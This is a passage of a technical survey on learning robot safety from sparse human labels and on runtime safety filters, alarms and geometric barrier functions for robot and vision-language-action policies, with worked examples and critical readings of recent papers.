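No critic in this section can detect a type of harm that never occurred in its data and that no label or margin describes. For example, the six critics of Bahety and colleagues would not flag putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove. Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures helps only if the robot's sensors detect what is unfamiliar. With the loaded cart, they don't detect it until the cart brakes.

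Some critics, including those of Ahmed and Begum and of Jang and colleagues, are also valid for only one policy, because they predict what happens if that policy continues. For a policy that brakes 0.8 m from a wall, reaching that point at full speed is safe, because the robot stops with 0.3 m to spare. If a builder retrains the policy to finish faster and it now brakes at 0.45 m, the old critic will still rate that state as safe, although the new policy will hit the wall. Adding a recovery controller also changes the robot's behaviour, so the critic's predictions do not cover the combination. Tayal and Nambi reduce this problem by continuing to train the critic as the policy changes.

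A critic that scores safety based on the best possible later actions does not depend on the task policy. Nakamura and colleagues could therefore use the same critic with a human operator and two different policies. However, its scores hold only if a fallback controller takes over in time and performs as well as it did in training.

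## Adding a few labels on trajectories or moments

Safe demonstrations lack examples of failure, but a builder can often supply them by having a person review some runs and label the bad ones. Labelling methods differ in how much effort they take and how much information they give the learner.

### What each label costs

Suppose a builder has 200 recorded runs, each lasting 20 s at 20 steps per second. Watching them all takes 67 minutes.

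| Label | Judgements | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the bad runs | 200 | Something in this run was unsafe |
| Press stop at the bad moment | 200 | The run was acceptable until this step |
| Choose the safer run of each pair | 100 | Which run is safer, but not whether either is acceptable |
| Label every step | 80,000 | Which steps were unsafe |

At one judgement per second, labelling every step would take 22 hours.

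If a person is already watching the robot, pressing stop gives the most information for their time. It takes no longer than marking the run, but it also picks out one of 400 steps, so it can carry up to 8.6 bits rather than at most one. The timing of the stop is imprecise because people take time to react.

Labelling takes even less work when people already record the events for other reasons, and *SafeMIL* gives the example of vehicle accidents. Comparisons are useful when people can tell which of two runs was gentler but can't say how gentle a run needs to be.

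### Finding the risky step

Labelling a whole run as bad doesn't show which steps were risky. Multiple-instance learning handles labels like this, which apply to a group (a "bag") rather than to its members. In the simplest version, each run is a bag of steps, and a run is bad if at least one of its steps is risky and good otherwise.

Suppose a robot brings a jug of water to a table. In a bad run, it lifts the jug, crosses the kitchen, carries the jug over a laptop and pours. A good run has the same steps except the one over the laptop. The three shared steps must be safe, so carrying the jug over the laptop must be the risky one.

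This reasoning fails when two steps always occur together. Suppose the laptop is on the left, and the operators who passed over it always used the robot's left arm, while everyone else used the right. The recordings fit three explanations equally well: passing over the laptop is the problem, using the left arm is the problem, or both are. A learner that splits the blame gives each a penalty of 0.5. It then rates carrying the jug over the laptop with the right arm as no worse than carrying it well clear of the laptop with the left.

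One good run that used the left arm and stayed clear of the laptop would settle the question, but more bad runs of the same kind would not help.

The description of each step also needs to be full enough. In good runs, the cart sometimes moves at full speed and sometimes has a gap of 0.4 m, but never both at once. A learner that checked speed and gap separately would accept both values and miss the crash.

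### Subtracting the bad runs

Usually nobody has checked the remaining runs, so the learner has a few runs marked bad and a large unlabelled pile that mixes good and bad. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE* (2023), treat this as a subtraction. Let d_N(s, a) be how often the bad runs visit state s and take action a, and let d_U be the same for the unlabelled pile. If a share b of the pile is bad, the good behaviour is

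d_P = (d_U − b d_N) / (1 − b)

The share b is unknown, so the method uses the largest value that leaves no frequency negative. This value is the smallest ratio d_U/d_N over all states and actions. The table shows how the steps divide if half of the cart's unlabelled runs are reckless.

| Step | Reckless runs | Unlabelled pile | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising far from the wall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
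| Braking at 0.8 m | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Full speed below 0.7 m | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The smallest ratio is 20/40, so b is 0.5, which is correct. The subtraction removes the reckless step and keeps the shared one.

This works because careful drivers never take the reckless step. If 10 per cent of their steps were reckless and 30 per cent were braking, the method would put b at 0.625 and still produce the last column. It would then be deleting a step that careful drivers sometimes take, which at least errs towards caution.

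The paper bounds this error by ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the smallest ratio d_P/d_N, but the proof contains a sign error and the correct bound is ε. If bad runs consist of a single action that good runs use half the time, ε is 0.5 and the formula gives a maximum error of 0.33, while the actual error is 0.5. The two bounds are almost equal when ε is small, which the method relies on.

A classifier estimates the ratio of d_N to d_U, and the method converts this estimate into a weight for each recorded step, which it uses to train the policy by weighted behavioural cloning. Jang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with bad runs from policies trained to ignore the safety cost. It was safer than four alternatives on every measure except the worst tenth of runs on a cart-and-pole task, where some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. It kept its reward on all tasks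 but one.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

The same subtraction works when the labelled runs are safe ones. Demonstrations serve as the known safe examples, and unlabelled rollouts are a mixture in which a share p of the steps is safe. A classifier d, which estimates the probability that a step is safe, can then minimise

p E_demo[−log d] + E_mix[−log(1 − d)] − p E_demo[−log(1 − d)]

The middle term treats the whole mixture as unsafe. The last term subtracts the part of the middle term that comes from safe steps. Without this correction, every safe step in the rollouts would count as a violation, as happens at first in the adversarial barrier method described earlier.

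The builder has to supply p. If 70 per cent of the mixture is safe but the builder assumes 50 per cent, subtracting the assumed safe share leaves 20 parts safe to 30 parts unsafe, so 40 per cent of what the classifier learns to treat as unsafe is safe. Jang and colleagues tested a method called DWBC with this loss reversed, so that the labelled runs were the unsafe ones. It was less safe than SafeDICE even after they tuned its settings.

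In 2024 Baiyu Peng and Aude Billard applied the idea to constraints and called their method positive-unlabelled constraint learning. They train a policy to generate runs that may break the unknown constraint, and label states from these runs as unsafe only if they are far enough from the demonstrations. They then train a classifier to separate these states from the demonstrated ones. The method does not require knowing p or the form of the constraint, but like other methods that rely on distance from the data, it can classify a harmless detour as unsafe.

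### Comparing groups of runs

*SafeMIL* applies multiple-instance learning to bags of whole runs. A bag of K marked runs contains no good run, while a bag of K unlabelled runs contains at least one with probability 1 − b^K. Even if 90 per cent of the unlabelled runs are bad (b = 0.9), this probability is 81 per cent for 16 runs and 99.9 per cent for 64.

A network ĉ(s, a) gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag B is the average total cost of its runs:

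S(B) = (1/K) Σ_τ Σ_t γ^t ĉ(s_t, a_t)

Here τ runs over the bag, t over the steps of each run, and γ is the discount factor. Training draws one bag of marked runs and one of unlabelled runs, and minimises

−log [ exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_mix)) ]

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.05 when the bad bag scores 3 points more. Steps that are equally common in both piles add the same amount to both scores, so their effects largely cancel. But the loss doesn't push their cost to zero, so the network learns only that these steps don't distinguish good runs from bad, which is weaker than learning that they are safe.

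The paper proves that the bad bag scores higher with probability 1 − b^K, assuming all bad runs have about the same cost. Real costs vary, and a single good run in a bag of 64 barely changes the average. Large bags probably help more because averaging evens out the differences between runs.

The policy learns by weighted behaviour cloning on the unlabelled runs, where a run with estimated cost C gets weight exp(−C/β). With β = 2, a run of cost 1 gets 7.4 times the weight of a run of cost 5.

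The tests used 50 marked and 200 unlabelled runs on each of six simulated tasks. In three, a robot (a walker, a swimmer or a four-legged "ant") had to move fast under a speed limit. In the other three, a point robot had to circle an area, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. SafeMIL had the lowest cost on the speed tasks and the goal task without giving up reward. An older method, T-REX, was safer on the circling task, and SafeMIL was only competitive on the button task. On the swimmer task, larger bags lowered the cost until it levelled off.

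The main result, a median performance 3.7 times better than the best alternative, is hard to interpret because the paper measures each method's cost relative to that of a reference policy trained with the true costs and rewards. If the reference policy has a cost of 20 and two methods have costs of 30 and 57, the differences are 10 and 37. Their ratio is 3.7, although the second method's total cost is only 1.9 times the first's.

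### Learning a cost, then a critic

SafeDICE assumes that each unlabelled run is either good or bad. Real runs lie on a scale, and *OSIL*, by the same three researchers as SafeMIL, allows for that. It trains three networks:

1. A cost model learns to give short pieces of marked runs (five steps long) a higher total cost than pieces of unlabelled runs. A second loss makes neighbouring steps look alike to the model.
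2. A critic learns the future cost to expect from each action, using the learned costs.
3. The policy minimises −E[log π(a|s)] + α E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))].

The first term in step 3 is ordinary cloning of the unlabelled runs. The second is the critic's estimate Q of the expected cost from the start s₀ of a run. α rises when the policy's actions have a higher cost than the recorded ones.

The method doesn't use a reward because it assumes that the unlabelled runs do the task well. A theorem justifies this by limiting how much reward a policy can lose if it stays close to the recorded behaviour. The limit is loose because it multiplies the square root of the distance between the policy and that behaviour by 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the most that one action can change the total reward. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 200ε.

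Using the same six tasks, the researchers drew 50 labelled runs at random from the 30 per cent with the highest true cost, excluding those with low reward. The table compares these runs with the full set, and the last column shows how well the learned cost matched the true cost.

| Task | Cost, marked / all | Reward, marked / all | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 616 / 125 | 4,007 / 2,810 | Good |
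| Swimmer | 155 / 110 | 202 / 158 | Partial |
| Ant | 460 / 122 | 2,927 / 2,615 | Good |
| Circling | 248 / 130 | 47.9 / 43.8 | Good |
| Goals | 84 / 39 | 23.3 / 20.5 | Partial |
| Buttons | 169 / 85 | 30.7 / 27.2 | Partial |

OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer overall than the alternatives and came close to a policy trained with the true costs and rewards. SafeDICE was no safer than plain behaviour cloning on most tasks, probably because the runs didn't divide into two kinds.

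On every task the marked runs also earned more reward, so behaviour that earns reward was more common among them. A learner given only the marks can wrongly treat some of that behaviour as dangerous, which is the same problem as in the example of the left arm and the laptop. This may explain why OSIL earned less reward with the learned cost than with the true cost on the goal and button tasks.

When the marked set included high-cost, low-reward runs, in which the robot was unsafe and also did the task badly, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of two tasks. A robot can do a task badly in many ways, and 50 runs don't cover them. Such runs are common in practice because a crash often ends the run before the robot has finished. The most useful runs to mark are those in which the robot completes the task unsafely, but they are also the easiest to overlook.

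### Pressing stop

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) build an alarm from human feedback. A person watches a policy, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. The alarm sounds when the robot comes within a distance r of any state at which the person stopped a run.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds, determines r from the stops themselves:

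1. For each of the N stops, find the distance to the nearest other stop.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted miss rate ε, set r to the distance at position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose someone stopped the cart four times at full speed, at gaps of 0.30, 0.34, 0.42 and 0.55 m. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.04, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.13 m. For a miss rate of 1 in 5, k is 4 and r is 0.13 m, so the alarm sounds when the gap falls to 0.68 m. For a miss rate of 2 in 5, k is 3 and r is 0.08 m, so the alarm sounds at 0.63 m.

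The guarantee assumes that a new failure comes from the same source as the old ones. The new failure is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is the most isolated of the N + 1 failures is at most 1 in N + 1. The number of stops therefore limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. With 19 stops, the lowest is 1 in 20, and a guarantee of 1 in 100 takes 99 stops.

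The alarm is guaranteed to miss at most a share ε of the runs that the person would have stopped. This guarantee is an average over possible sets of stops, so the miss rate for a particular set may be higher. In a simpler version of conformal prediction, which sets the threshold on separate data, about one in seven sets of 19 stops would give a true miss rate above 10 per cent when the target is 5 per cent.

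The guarantee also doesn't cover how early the alarm sounds. The proof uses only the final state of each run, so an alarm that sounds just as the person would press stop still satisfies the guarantee. If the person presses stop when the cart is 0.3 m from the wall, the cart can't brake in time. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps earlier instead. At 20 steps per second, going back five steps moves the stop from 0.3 to 0.55 m from the wall.

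The method also puts no limit on false alarms. To reduce them, it can subtract the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest stop, then set the threshold on the difference in the same way. In a simulation of a drone among unknown obstacles, with 25 recorded collisions, this version raised fewer false alarms than one that used only the stops. A version that used only the safe states did poorly, because new starting positions often lay far from every safe recording. A random forest, a standard classifier, did about as well as the best version once it gave equal weight to safe and unsafe examples.

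The method also worked from camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 of them. The alarm compared images after reducing each to 400 numbers. Average miss rates stayed below the target with all four compression methods tested, but a simple statistical method caused fewer false alarms than a large pretrained vision model. About 22.5 per cent of flights went wrong, so with a permitted miss rate of 5 per cent, roughly 1.1 per cent of all flights would fail without warning.

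All of this assumes that new failures resemble the recorded ones. If the two distributions differ by a total variation distance d, the miss rate can rise by up to N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²). (The printed theorem has the inequality reversed.) With 19 stops and d = 0.1, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises from 5 per cent to 23 per cent. Changing the policy can cause such a shift, because a robot that learns to steer around the flagged states will make its remaining errors elsewhere.

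### Choosing between two runs

Fan and colleagues used comparisons to improve π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on tabletop tasks from their benchmark. They scored 1,600 of its rollouts against their written safety limits and formed 607 pairs. Both rollouts in each pair began from the same state and completed the task, so they would get the same success label, but only one stayed within the limits.

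They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the safe run in each pair more likely, relative to the unsafe one, than it was under the original model. The table gives results on 200 test runs from new starting states.

| Model | Success | Safe runs | Unsafe successes | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% | 0.107 |
| Trained, average of three | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% | 0.060 |
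| Trained, best of three | 100.0% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.034 |

On average, training reduced unsafe runs by 39 per cent, while successful runs fell by fewer than two in 200. Results varied widely between repeats, so a builder who trains only once may do noticeably better or worse than average.

This gain came from explicit labels based on written specifications and exact simulator readings, with no person judging the runs. Somebody watching a video could not tell a contact of 190 N from one of 210 N, so human comparisons would be noisier. If the model was as unsafe in the 1,600 rollouts as in the test, only about 230 of them were unsafe successes, and a person would have had to watch the rest as well to find them. Training and testing used the same limits, so the gain doesn't show whether the model avoids hazards that the limits leave out.

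### Wrong, missing and conflicting labels

*OSIL* tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing up to half of the marked runs on the circling task with ordinary ones. Performance fell as the share of wrong labels grew, but the method still beat the alternatives when 20 per cent were wrong. Random replacements are a mild test, though, because people make the same mistakes repeatedly. For example, if nobody can see excessive force on the video, every run with excessive force goes unmarked.

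It also matters whether a bad run is labelled good or a good run is labelled bad. Under the strict multiple-instance rule, every step in a good run counts as safe, so labelling one bad run good makes its risky step count as safe in all the other runs too. Methods that compare averages are less affected, because a single run has little influence on an average.

An accidental press can be worse for the stop alarm than a missed one. Suppose the person who stopped the cart four times also pressed the button by accident at 1.5 m. That stop is 0.95 m from its nearest neighbour, the largest such distance among the five stops. The smallest miss rate the method can guarantee is now 1 in 6, and at that rate r equals this largest distance, so the alarm would sound from 2.45 m. Accepting a miss rate of 1 in 3 brings r back to 0.13 m, although the alarm would still sound briefly around 1.5 m.

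Rare hazards may be missing from a small set of labels. If one kind of failure makes up 5 per cent of all failures, there is a 38 per cent chance that none of 19 stops includes it, and still an 8 per cent chance that none of 50 marked runs does. A guarantee that an alarm misses at most 5 per cent of failures doesn't solve this, because the alarm could meet it while missing every failure of that kind, even if that kind is the most harmful.

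Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing where the drone started, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. When a quarter of the recorded collisions involved one group of obstacles, the miss rate stayed near its 5 per cent target however common those collisions later became, but it rose sharply when the recordings contained none. A few examples of each known hazard are therefore more useful than many examples of the most common one, and a builder may have to stage the rare ones in simulation.

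Annotators may also disagree about what is unsafe. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate alarm from each annotator's stops and checking how many of the other annotator's stops it catches. If both alarms catch about the expected share, the builder can pool the data. If not, the robot can run both alarms and respond to either.

That covers everything anyone considers dangerous, but the most cautious person then determines when the alarm goes off. If that person stops the cart at 0.9 m, the alarm would go off in every ordinary run, because the drivers brake between 0.7 and 0.9 m. Before keeping such an alarm, the builder should find out whether that person has noticed a real hazard or is just more nervous than the others.

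## Acting on the learned safety estimate while the robot runs

With a safety boundary, a critic or an alarm, a builder still has to decide what the robot does when the estimate indicates danger. There are five main responses, and each can cause harm in the wrong situation.

| Response | What it requires | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Room to brake, and a state in which standing still is safe | The robot holds hot liquid or blocks an exit |
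| Ask a person | Someone available, and time for an answer | The robot reaches the hazard first |
| Make the smallest change to the action | A boundary that is correct for this robot, and at least one permitted action | No action is permitted, or the change leads somewhere the policy can't cope |
| Switch to a recovery controller | A controller that works from the states where it takes over | The recovery motion hits something else |
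| Retrain the policy | Recorded problems, and time before the next run | The new policy makes its errors in other places |

Suppose an arm carries a cup of hot tea at 0.5 m/s. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 2.5 cm. Under steady braking at that rate, the surface of the tea tilts by about 27°, which raises it by 2 cm at the rim of a cup 8 cm wide, and sloshing can raise it further. Braking at 1 m/s² reduces the rise to about 4 mm, but the arm then needs 12.5 cm to stop, so the safety estimate has to trigger braking 10 cm earlier when the arm is holding tea.

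Asking a person takes even longer. If an answer takes two seconds, the cart travels 2 m at full speed while waiting, then needs another 0.5 m to brake. Asking is therefore mostly useful once the robot is in a state where it can wait.

### The smallest change

A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, write the usual version as an optimisation problem:

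minimise ½‖ã − a‖² over ã, subject to ḣ(x, ã) ≥ −α h(x)

Here a is the policy's action, ã is the action the robot will carry out, and h is a barrier function. If a already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the closest action to a that does. When ḣ depends linearly on the action, finding ã is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in milliseconds.

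For the cart, h is the gap minus the stopping distance. If the policy asks for braking of b m/s² at speed v, the solution is

b̃ = max(b, 1 − αh/v)

as long as the result is no more than 1, the most the brakes can deliver. With α = 2, full speed and a gap of 0.8 m, a policy that wants to keep cruising gets braking of 0.4 m/s², while a policy that already brakes at 0.7 gets 0.7.

At full speed and a gap of 0.4 m, the formula requires 1.2 m/s², so the problem has no solution. The filter needs a fallback for this case, and the best one available is full braking, although it comes too late to prevent the crash.

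Two hazards can also conflict. Suppose a second cart follows so closely that it will hit the first if the first brakes harder than 0.3 m/s². At a gap of 0.8 m, the wall requires braking of at least 0.4 m/s², so no action satisfies both conditions, and an emergency stop would make the second cart hit the first. With braking limited to 0.3 m/s², the first cart needs 1.67 m to stop. The builder has to compute the boundary for both hazards together, because a filter that looks only at the current step will detect the conflict too late.

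### Choosing the threshold

A filter that relies on a learned critic needs a threshold, and every threshold trades missed hazards against needless interventions. This table uses invented counts for 1,000 runs, 50 of which would cause harm without the filter.

| Intervene if predicted margin is below | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 35 | 15 | 20 |
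| 0.1 m | 44 | 6 | 95 |
| 0.2 m | 48 | 2 | 285 |
| 0.3 m | 50 | 0 | 570 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 m adds about eight needless interventions for each extra hazard caught, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 m adds more than 140.

Interventions can cause injuries too, so accepting any number of needless ones to prevent one injury can do more harm than good. If one needless intervention in 100 does harm, and the robot avoids every hazard that the filter catches, the four thresholds lead to about 15, 7, 5 and 6 harmful runs. Under these assumptions, 0.2 m is safer than 0.3 m even though it misses two hazards.

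The balance also depends on how common hazards are. At 0.2 m, 86 per cent of the interventions in the table are unnecessary. If hazards were ten times rarer, 98 per cent would be, and operators might well start to ignore the filter or switch it off.

### Corrections that lead away from the demonstrations

A filter can push a robot running a cloned policy into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where the policy's actions are unreliable. For example, if the robot heads for a post and the filter pushes it to one side, where no demonstrator ever drove, the policy may steer it straight back towards the post. The filter then pushes it away again, so the robot avoids hitting the post but can't get past it.

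Huang and colleagues tested a safety filter on a real arm controlled by two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path. Both models hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. But with the filter, π0.5's success rate fell from 30 to 5 per cent on the sponge task and from 45 to 5 per cent on the drawer task. GR00T's rose from 35 to 40 per cent on the sponge task and fell from 70 to 40 per cent on the drawer task. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so only the larger changes are meaningful.

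### Braking along the planned path

A filter can avoid the problem by changing the robot's speed and leaving its path alone. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, do this for diffusion policies and other policies that generate chunks of actions. Their method, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), has three steps:

1. Turn the chunk into a smooth trajectory that the arm can follow.
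2. Compute all the space that the arm and any nearby person could occupy in the next moments, allowing for sensor delay, measurement error and limits on how fast the person can move.
3. Check whether the arm can follow the next short piece of the trajectory and then brake to a stop along the same path without breaking the safety rule. If it can, carry out that piece. If not, carry out the last stopping motion that passed the check.

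The safety proof relies on the arm always having a verified stop available. The rule for contact depends on the task. When sorting blocks next to a person, the arm must be stationary whenever contact is possible. When taking a block from someone's hand or feeding them, the arm may make contact below an energy limit of 0.265 J for a hand that can move freely and 0.001 J near the eye.

The policy observes camera images and joint angles but not speed, so an arm that has slowed down looks no different from one at normal speed.

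In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the average success rate was 69 per cent under the no-contact rule and 70 per cent with the filter off. A barrier-function filter averaged 4 per cent. It failed in all 100 runs on two of the tasks, so it may be a weak example of its kind, but a test on a real arm also favoured PACS. The arm sorted blocks in 80 per cent of runs with PACS and 43 per cent with the barrier function. Planning through the whole chunk also improved results. A version that handled one action at a time succeeded in only 41 per cent of the simulated runs.

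Across all the real tasks, PACS never broke the safety rule, while the unfiltered policies broke it in every run. A violation means that the spaces the arm and the person could occupy overlapped while the arm was moving too fast, so a policy could break the rule without hitting anyone.

The guarantee fails if the person moves faster than the assumed limit. A motionless arm counts as safe under the guarantee, even if it has stopped with a fork in somebody's mouth. If a fixed object blocks the path, the arm stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such objects to future work.

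### Demonstrating more than one way to do the task

Huang and colleagues let the filter push the arm off its path and train the policy to cope. They began with 50 ordinary demonstrations per task and added 150 of one of three kinds:

- *Ordinary* demonstrations repeat the direct path.
- *Diverse* demonstrations take curved paths or pass to the left or right, with nothing in the way.
- *Avoidance* demonstrations go over or around an obstacle that blocks the direct path.

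The table gives the share of runs that finished the task without a collision, with the filter active.

| Added demonstrations | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Diverse | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The diverse demonstrations are more useful to most builders, because they can be recorded without an obstacle, a filter or knowledge of the hazard. The advantage also held for obstacles with new sizes, shapes and positions. With only 50 added demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still finished the sponge task safely in 50 per cent of runs with diverse data and 60 per cent with avoidance data.

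These extra paths suit generative policies, because a squared-error policy could average them and head for the obstacle.

Diverse training did not remove the need for the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of runs after diverse training and 65 per cent after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50 and 35 per cent.

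The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiment. It shows that adding demonstrations brings the training data closer to the states the filtered robot visits, but it assumes that the added demonstrations are themselves closer to those states, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. The proof also treats the visited states as fixed, although retraining the policy changes where the robot goes.

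### Alarms that learn from successful runs

Some builders have neither a boundary nor a critic, only a policy and a collection of successful runs. They can still build an alarm.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues' FAIL-Detect method, from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), scores each moment of a run. Their best-performing score measures how unlikely the current observation would be in a successful run. An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold that varies during the run. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from successful runs, which limits the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm. The threshold does not limit missed failures, whereas the alarm that Feldman and colleagues built from human stops limits missed failures but not false alarms.

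Balanced accuracy averaged about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robots. These averages use the best score for each setting, which a builder would not know in advance. If 10 runs in 100 fail, an alarm that catches 74 per cent of failures and stays silent in 74 per cent of successes will catch about seven failures and interrupt about 23 successful runs.

The alarms often coincided with visible events, such as a part slipping out of the gripper or a hammer falling as one arm passed it to the other. Such alarms help an engineer find out what went wrong, but they come too late to prevent the drop. On the real robots, thresholds set in familiar conditions also flagged nearly every run in some unfamiliar ones. New thresholds helped, but setting them required collecting successful runs in those conditions first.

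FIPER, which Römer and colleagues published separately from PACS, reduces false alarms by requiring two warnings at once. The first comes from a network trained on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network. A large mismatch between their outputs means that the observation is unfamiliar. The second warning is high entropy in the policy's possible actions, which occurs when they are scattered over many directions. At the post, a policy that steers clearly left or right has widely separated actions but low entropy, because it has only two options.

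The alarm sounds only when both warnings have persisted for a short time. Requiring both removes some false alarms but can also make the alarm miss failures. If each warning independently catches 90 per cent of failures, the alarm catches only 81 per cent. Neither warning would catch the loaded cart, because the scene looks familiar and the policy is confident.

### Why an alarm is not yet avoidance

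An alarm prevents harm only if the robot has time to react and can find a better action. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested in simulation whether the robot could find one. At each decision, a vision-language-action model could propose 16 candidate action chunks. Bolla's filter tried them in an exact copy of the simulator, starting with the chunk the robot would normally use. If that chunk broke a safety limit, the filter chose the candidate with the fewest violations. If every candidate broke a limit, it also tried two fallback motions: lifting the arm, and lifting it away from the nearest object.

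With this perfect predictor, the share of π0.5's runs that were safe rose from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent on one set of tasks, while its success rate fell from 88 to 83 per cent.

Bolla then tested learned critics on the same candidates. The best critic ranked a dangerous case above a safe one 86 per cent of the time, but a critic with no information about the action did equally well. When ranking candidates at a single decision, the critics were right only 55 to 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. They had learned which situations were dangerous but hardly anything about how to get out of them, likely because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates.

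In about 43 per cent of the decisions where the normal chunk was unsafe, none of the 64 candidates was safe. Trying only the two fallback motions, without ranking the other candidates, came within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's safety on one set of tasks and 3.5 on the other. For this kind of system, designing good fallback motions would probably help more than training a better ranking.

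The exact simulator is a research tool that a builder could not deploy. When the normal chunk was unsafe, the check took 5 to 8 s, but the robot had only 0.25 s. On one set of tasks, a typical error of 3 mm in the object positions given to the simulator removed 70 per cent of the safety gain.

### Collisions on successful journeys

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) found a similar shortage of safe alternatives in navigation. It tested six published agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. Depending on the agent, 38.5 to 56.8 per cent of successful journeys included contact with a wall or furniture. The simulator normally lets an agent slide along whatever it touches. Without sliding, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, because agents got stuck on obstacles they had been sliding past.

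They then compared signals that might predict a collision within the next three movements. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence and uncertainty | 0.30–0.67 |
| Free space ahead, from depth images | 0.76–0.83 |
| Earlier blocked movements at the same spot | 0.86–0.98 |

The movement history scores highest because an agent that has just failed to move forward will fail again if it repeats the attempt. However, the history can't be used to predict the first contact. At places where the agent had not yet got stuck, depth still scored 0.71 to 0.85, while the policy's signals scored 0.48 to 0.65.

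Choosing the policy's next-best option would rarely have helped, because only 0.4 to 4.0 per cent of risky decisions had a safe alternative that the policy rated nearly as highly as its first choice.

Pham and colleagues therefore built a guard that replaces the movement itself. It blocks a forward step if the same step failed before, or if the depth image shows less than 5 cm of clearance where the step would end. The agent then turns to the nearest clear direction, takes one step and returns control to the policy. After three depth-based blocks in a row, or 12 in a journey, the guard allows steps that fail the depth check, to avoid trapping the agent.

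With sliding off, the guard removed 62 to 98 per cent of colliding steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five agents. With sliding on, success barely changed, but the share of journeys that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. The next table shows what each part contributed for one agent, ETP-R1, with sliding off.

| Guard | Success | Success without contact | Colliding steps per journey |
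|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Movement history only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| Depth only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| Exact map of free space | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

Movement history got the agent unstuck, and depth prevented first contacts. Doubling the required clearance to 10 cm improved the results further, to 59.1 per cent success and 47.0 per cent without contact, so needless interventions evidently do little harm when an agent can turn and plan again.

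Depending on the agent, 49 to 62 per cent of the remaining colliding steps happened during the guard's own escape movements, when the agent hit a boundary that the depth image didn't show. "Contact" here means only that the simulator shortened a movement. The study measured no forces, included no moving people and used no real robot.

### When a hand-written geometric filter is better

If the hazard is a collision and the robot can measure where things are, a builder may not need to learn a safety estimate. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) enclose the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid and write the barrier function by hand. For two spheres, this function would be the distance between their centres minus both radii. Nobody has to record a crash or label a run, and an engineer can check the formula.

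The robot still has to touch the object it is picking up, so the filter has to identify that object. Park and colleagues found that a single attention head in π0.5 reliably focuses on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter uses this head to identify the target at every step and treats everything else as an obstacle. It also updates the position of every object 20 times a second and stops the arm if no safe action exists.

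They compared it with a filter that locates the obstacle once, at the start of the run. With stationary obstacles, the two performed similarly overall. The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks with a moving obstacle.

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Safe successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 71% | 26% |
| Positions updated at every step | 27% | 56% |

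A 27 per cent collision rate is still far from safe. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit things, and errors in the estimated shapes and positions cause further collisions.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that its learned filters reduced collisions, but robots whose filters had to infer obstacle positions from images still collided often on two tasks. A builder who can measure those positions should give them to the filter directly.

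Geometry is less useful when harm depends on more than distance. A geometric filter can keep a cup of tea away from a laptop, but it does not limit how hard the arm brakes. Bolla's safety limits covered pushed objects, contact forces and tilted loads, and a hand-written rule favouring more clearance ranked the candidate actions no better than the learned critics.

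## Testing whether the result is safe

Testing whether a robot is safe requires safety labels, even if the robot learned to avoid hazards without them, because someone has to decide what counts as a violation. If the tester uses the learned boundary to define violations, the test shows only that the robot stays within that boundary, which may be in the wrong place. The tester should therefore write the safety requirements first, then test the boundary alone, then test the policy and filter together, and run enough trials to support any claim that the robot is safe.

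### Writing the requirements

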